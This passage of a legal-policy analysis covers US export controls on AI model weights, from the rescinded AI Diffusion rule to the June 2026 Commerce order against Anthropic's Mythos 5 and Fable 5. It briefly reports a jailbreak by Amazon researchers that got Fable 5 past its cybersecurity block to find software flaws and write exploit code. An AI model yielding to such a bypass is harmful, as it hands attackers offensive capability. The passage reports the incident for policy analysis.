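The department also argued that it was only exercising its enforcement discretion. It compared the release with a Justice Department memorandum on prosecuting illegal border crossings, which GAO had found in 2018 did not need to go to Congress. GAO distinguished the two because the memorandum had not changed anyone's legal rights or duties, whereas BIS had set aside a whole set of license requirements, including those for weights. GAO cited the department's own statement that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third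 parties".

GAO's argument is stronger. BIS had announced in advance that it would pursue no violations, and it described the rule's requirements in the past tense. That is different from choosing among cases because an agency lacks the staff to pursue them all. GAO's conclusion had little practical effect, though, because GAO cannot make an agency enforce a rule, and BIS kept its policy.

The Commerce Department confirmed to GAO that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official compilation of federal rules. In its decision, GAO cited several of the weight provisions, including the license requirement and red flag 28, from the online edition as it stood on April 17, 2026.

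### The slow path to a repeal

BIS first planned a separate repeal. The federal government regularly publishes an agenda of the rules that agencies are working on. The spring 2025 edition listed the AI Diffusion rule's identification number, 0694-AJ90, under a new title, "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion". An agenda entry only announces a plan, so this one had no more legal effect than the press release.

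The replacement that Kessler had promised was slow to appear. 3DTested, a hardware site, relays a Reuters report that the administration sent a draft called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to other agencies for review in late February 2026, then withdrew it in March without explanation. An official told Reuters that the draft never got past an early stage. It concerned AI hardware and would reportedly have required investments from foreign companies.

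The draft was named after the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan, which suggested a move away from restricting models. The plan called for exporting America's "full AI technology stack", including models, to every country willing to join an American alliance. BIS then scheduled the formal rescission, together with the plan's export measures, for the end of September 2026.

It missed that date by seven weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect when BIS published it on November 19, "formally rescinds" the regulations that implemented the AI Diffusion rule. Its number, 0694-AK50, differs from that of the old agenda item, so BIS evidently folded the repeal into a larger project instead of completing that item.

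ECCN 4E091 is therefore no longer in the EAR. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) names it among the provisions that BIS removed. Gayed lists the others that dealt with weights:

- the foreign direct product rule in section 734.9(l)
- the license requirement in section 742.6
- red flag 28
- License Exception AIA
- the definition of "model weights"

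When BIS repealed the rule, it kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for chips and a license exception for chip manufacturing, both of which concern hardware.

It is debatable whether the November rule is the promised replacement. Its new controls cover chips, the factories that make them and the data centers that rent them out, mainly to keep Chinese companies from using American computing power remotely. It contains no substitute for the control on weights. BIS's press release for the new rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), mentions neither weights nor the AI Diffusion rule. It credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the new rule, which suggests that BIS was not fully in charge of it. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, and BIS may revise the rule afterward,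 but restoring a control on weights would take a new amendment.

BIS has not clearly settled how it will treat exports made while the old text was in force, a question Pillsbury raised before the repeal. A prosecution now seems very unlikely, since the government would have to punish a company for breaking a rule that it had publicly said it would not enforce and has since deleted.

### No record of enforcement

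In the November rule, BIS states that the AI Diffusion rule "has never been enforced". The compliance date for weights passed on May 15, 2025, but in practice nobody had to comply, so there are no penalties, settlements or court decisions showing how BIS would have counted a chain of fine-tunes or whether it would have treated an adapter as a controlled item.

The forecasts on both sides also remain untested. Critics predicted that restrictions would help Chinese suppliers. A Chinese model led the published models by December 2026, but the rule was not in operation, so this neither confirms nor refutes the prediction. Nor can anyone credit the weight control with preventing a theft.

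The nearest thing to a precedent is a June 2026 case about car parts. According to Miller & Chevalier, BIS penalized the German company Bosch about $36 million over sensors and software that two of its German subsidiaries had made for the Chinese technology company Huawei or its affiliates. BIS claimed jurisdiction because equipment derived from US technology was a "major component" of the plants that produced them. It had used the same reasoning to claim jurisdiction over weights trained in foreign data centers on US-controlled chips. The Bosch case makes it more plausible that BIS could have enforced that claim against a foreign AI developer. But it doesn't show how BIS could have done the harder task of proving how many operations went into a model, because the case depended on what equipment Bosch used and who its customers were.

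## How has US export law reached model weights since the rescission?

The Commerce Control List no longer has an entry for model weights. US export law can still apply to them through controls that depend on who receives an item, what the recipient will do with it, or which company is sending it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used one of these controls to require a license for foreign access to two Anthropic models. The AI Diffusion rule had not required a license for that kind of access. None of these controls has a test for derived weights.

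### Controls based on the user and the use

Without ECCN 4E091, most closed weights are probably EAR99, so an American developer can generally send them to a Brazilian bank without a license. Part 744 of the EAR restricts exports to certain users and for certain uses, and many of these restrictions apply even to EAR99 items. An exporter needs a license if it knows an item will help make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or will go to a military-intelligence agency in China, Russia or certain other countries. Exports to companies on the Entity List, BIS's public blacklist, often need a license too. Separately, Treasury Department sanctions generally bar Americans from dealing with people and companies the department has blocked.

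Part 744 treats derived weights the same as any others. Sending a fine-tuned or quantized closed model to a Chinese military-intelligence agency requires a license, regardless of the model's training history or how many computational operations its training used.

The hard part is proving what the exporter knew. NSPC Batten's *Beyond Export Controls* calls it nearly impossible to show knowledge of the end use through code or changes to a model's weights. That is true of the code and weights, but contracts and emails can show what an exporter knew. A developer that sells a general-purpose model through a reseller may not know who ends up with it.

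Published weights remain outside these export controls because section 734.7 excludes them from the EAR. Section 744.6 reaches a little further because it restricts Americans' activities as well as their shipments. An American engineer who knowingly fine-tuned a published model for a Chinese military-intelligence agency could need a license for the work, even though anyone may download the original weights.

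### The May 2025 policy statement

BIS applied part 744 to AI training in a policy statement of May 13, 2025, which accompanied the announcement that it would rescind the AI Diffusion rule. It warned that training models on advanced chips could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in arms-embargoed countries, including China, or in Macau. A company that knows a model is for such a use may need a license in these situations:

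- It exports advanced chips to a foreign cloud provider that will train the model for a company headquartered in one of those places.
- It is a cloud provider that already has the chips and begins using them for that purpose.
- It is American and supports the training in some other way, such as by performing a contract.

BIS also warned that foreign companies could end up on the Entity List for training such models.

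The statement sets no minimum number of operations and refers to training, which on a natural reading includes fine-tuning. If the Chinese researchers who built ChatBIT from Llama 2 had rented advanced chips from a provider in Singapore that knew they were working for military intelligence, the provider could have needed a license, even though the weights were free to download. But the statement covers the chips and services used in training, not the resulting model.

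### The order against Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos that Anthropic had blocked from doing cybersecurity tasks. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign national could have either model. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. The company could not sort its users by nationality in that time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

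The trigger was a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, which researchers at Amazon had used to make Fable 5 find software flaws and write code showing how to exploit them. David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, described the result as making a cyber weapon operable, and the administration said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

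Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs a license for particular exports. Such letters take effect immediately, without a public rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has sent them fairly regularly about chip exports to China, often before a public restriction, but calls the breadth of Lutnick's letter unprecedented.

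Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern. The Export Control Reform Act, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

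Neither ground fits the order easily. Section 744.22 concerns specific countries, but the order also applied to Canadians and Germans. The government could argue that a Chinese agency might use the models through an account in Canada. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the fear of foreign military intelligence some factual basis, but it found no precedent for using that fear to restrict all foreign persons worldwide.

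On the emerging-technology provision, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process in the statute. They also asked what would justify lifting the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). At a July hearing, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said that "is informed" letters don't necessarily go through the interagency process used for licenses (S&P Global, 2026). His statement explains the use of section 744.22(b) but doesn't answer the members' question about emerging technology.

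### Weights, access or both?

According to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story published by News Times, the license requirement covered exports, reexports, in-country transfers and deemed exports of "the Mythos or Fable models". The letter's operative sentence doesn't mention weights or remote access.

Sending a weight file abroad is an export, and Commerce evidently treated remote use of a model as one too. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on June 26 Lutnick exempted a list of approved entities and their foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic then began restoring their access to the model, and nothing suggested it would hand over the weights. If the order had covered only weights, those users would not have needed an exemption.

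The AI Diffusion rule did nearly the opposite of the June order. If Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations to train, as one outside guess suggests, the 2025 rule would have required a license to send its weights to a Canadian company unless License Exception AIA applied. The same company could have queried the model freely, and Anthropic's permanent foreign employees could have worked with the weights. The June order covered both foreign users and foreign employees until Lutnick exempted Anthropic's own staff from the Mythos 5 restriction.

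In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), law professor Alan Rozenshtein separates three things the government might have been controlling: the weights, dangerous answers, and any access at all. He finds that weights fit export law best because they are the actual technology. But a control on weights alone would not have affected ordinary users, whose prompts go to Anthropic's servers. It would mainly have affected foreign employees, possibly including people needed to fix the problem.

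A model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information necessary to develop or use an item already subject to the EAR, such as equipment for cyberattacks. That theory could justify blocking particular answers, but it is a weaker basis for denying access to a Canadian lawyer who uses the model to review contracts. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick's letter named the models but no controlled items that their answers might help to develop.

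There is considerable support for the view that access is not an export:

- BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of software as outside export controls if the user received no technology or source code.
- BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology does not amount to releasing it.
- The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked it.

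Harvard Law Review expects Commerce to reply that access amounts to release because users can distill a model from its answers. It counters that the EAR exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though people can sometimes reconstruct source code from it with difficulty. Distillation is an even weaker case for treating access as release, because the distilled model's weights are new and nobody recovers the original's.

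The critics have the better legal argument, but the courts may never rule on it. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, and Lutnick withdrew the order a week later.

Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic might have relied on the exclusion for published items in section 734.7. That seems doubtful for the weights, since nobody outside the company could download them. Oddly, if the exclusion is read literally, posting the weights for anyone to download might have taken them outside the EAR, even though Anthropic needed a license to let a Canadian query Fable 5. Lutnick would surely have objected to such a release, and Anthropic did not want to try it.

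### Did the order cover modified versions?

The operative sentence did not mention modified or derived versions. The closest case was Mythos 5 and the restricted version of it sold as Fable 5, and Commerce named both.

A quantized copy of Fable 5 would almost certainly have counted as Fable 5, since compressing a file doesn't make it a different product. A copy that Anthropic had fine-tuned for a customer probably would have too, although the customer could have argued that it was a separate model. It is less clear whether the order covered successors. "The Mythos or Fable models" could describe a whole family, but Harvard Law Review quotes the letter as specifying "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model". If the order had still been in force when Anthropic released Fable 5.1, the company would have had to ask whether it applied to the new model.

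Commerce's withdrawal of Mythos 5 seems not to have covered a model distilled from it. Anthropic kept all its other models available, including Opus 4.8, which an outside commenter suspects Anthropic made partly by distilling Mythos 5. According to Spencer Fane, Anthropic's tests found that Opus 4.8 could reproduce the results of the Amazon jailbreak. If both claims are right, Commerce withdrew Mythos 5 but left available a weaker model, partly distilled from it, that could produce the same results that had caused the alarm.

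The order may also have applied to products built around the models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* warned that companies might need controls on internal tools and AI agents that automatically send requests to a controlled model. The AI Diffusion rule didn't cover products for sending requests to a model, because they contain none of its weights.

### How the order ended

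Lutnick withdrew the license requirement on June 30, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide again the next day. In return, Anthropic had committed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. It also trained a new classifier to screen use of the model, which blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time.

That remedy protects only the service. Someone who stole Fable 5's weights could run the model without the classifier, so the fix that satisfied Commerce would have done little about the danger that led BIS to write the 2025 rule.

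Lutnick reserved the right to bring the license requirement back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick set no criteria for bringing it back and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

The government now relies mainly on a framework for testing models before release. President Trump ordered its creation on June 2 in a directive that disclaims any mandatory licensing. Officials were to develop a classified benchmarking process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration finalized the framework in early August without publishing it. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still found it unclear which models were covered. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a fine-tuned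 version of a covered model needs its own testing.

Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path in the executive order. Participation is formally voluntary, but a developer that declines has reason to expect a letter from BIS.

### Remote chips and distillation

The interim final rule of November 19, 2026 controls hardware. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, exporters need a license for advanced chips that will be used in data centers supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies. Before the rule, a Chinese laboratory could often train on chips in another country, although BIS already restricted chips for data centers that Chinese companies own abroad. In guidance of May 31, BIS (2026) stressed that it was still enforcing that older requirement, even though it was not enforcing the AI Diffusion rule's worldwide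 requirement.

The November rule can make it harder to produce a derived model, but it doesn't control the model afterward. It will probably affect light fine-tuning least, since that may not need enough chips to count as significant computing power. It would have a much greater effect on a laboratory that wanted to repeat Cursor's heavy retraining of a published model.

The rule also bears on distillation, since training a student model requires chips as well as a teacher model. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) reports that in July 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling an American model and of using export-controlled Nvidia servers in Thailand. Within hours, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations were possible for distillation that amounted to theft of intellectual property. The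 threat was somewhat credible, but S&P Global reported that month that BIS had added no one to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008.

If BIS put Moonshot on the Entity List, American companies would often need a license to send it chips or closed weights, but Moonshot could still download published American models. The listing would not change the status of Moonshot's published models, so a company like Cursor could keep building on them, though Cursor might need a license to send unpublished improvements back to Moonshot.

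Treasury sanctions could cause more trouble for such a company, because they can prohibit dealings with Moonshot in either direction. The sanctions statute exempts "informational materials", but it is uncertain whether a court would decide that a file of weights qualifies. Either way, the government would not be judging how much of a derived model came from Moonshot or how much training someone else had added.

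### How these tools compare with the 2025 rule

| Tool | Public threshold for models | Published weights | Derived weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion rule | 10^26 operations | Exempt | Limit on extra training for models built on published weights; modified closed models stayed controlled |
| Part 744 and the 2025 policy statement | None | Outside the EAR, but help from Americans may need a license | No separate test |
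| June 2026 order | None; it named two models | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Testing framework | Classified benchmarks | Not public | Not public |
| November 2026 rule | None; it covers chips | Not controlled | Not controlled |
| Entity List or sanctions for distillation | None; they name companies | Free under the EAR, less certain under sanctions | No separate test |

The 2025 rule was the only one that let a developer determine in advance whether a fine-tuned model might need a license. The rule was sometimes ambiguous, and it was incomplete because Note 2 set no floor, but a hospital that lightly fine-tuned a published model could see that it did not need a license.

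The silence since then matters less for published weights, because section 734.7 still applies. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) observes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and argues that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. If BIS tried to require licenses for publication, it would face the free-speech objections it avoided in 2025. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unsettled whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway.

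### Letters or written rules?

One argument for acting model by model is speed. Lutnick's letter took effect within hours and lasted 18 days, whereas BIS took 18 months to remove the AI Diffusion rule after announcing that it would. A letter can also respond to a danger discovered after release, such as a jailbreak, which a count of training operations would not reveal. The old threshold would also have missed some capable models, since Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train.

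Kessler defended the June decision, saying that it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and that he did not think more regulation meant more national security. Officials may also have good reasons to keep their criteria secret, since a published list of worrying abilities could help an adversary decide what to look for.

Critics object most to the unequal treatment. Anthropic said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, yet Commerce restricted only Anthropic, which was already in a public fight with the Pentagon. The House members asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability and whether the department had tested them all against one standard. Note 2 of the 2025 rule required part of that comparison, because it exempted closed models that were no better than those anyone could download. Commerce can issue a letter without any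 such comparison, so outsiders can't tell whether it is responding to a special danger or acting on a grudge.

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) raise a different objection in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, that sudden shutdowns push foreign customers toward open models. They note that the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised that anyone could run it on their own hardware. Z.ai must have started building the model before the order, so the release is better evidence of good marketing than of a shift in demand. Their usage figures are also weak evidence about the order, because the rise they report in Chinese models' share of traffic on one large platform began in late 2024. The concern is still plausible, but it applies to any export control on access, written or not.

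Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, provided that Congress sets out a fair and transparent process. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to write the standards. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could act more quickly by publishing a temporary entry in the 0Y521 series, a holding category for items not yet on the control list, and stating the technical features that concern it. A letter could cover an emergency while officials wrote the entry.

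Derived weights strengthen the argument for a published rule, because an "is informed" letter binds only the company that receives it. Suppose Anthropic had already given Fable 5's weights to a German cloud company, which had fine-tuned them and planned to send the new version to a customer in India. The German company would not have received Lutnick's letter. Even if it had read about the order in the news, it could not have known whether its version still counted as Fable 5. BIS could have sent the company a separate letter, but only if BIS knew the copy existed.
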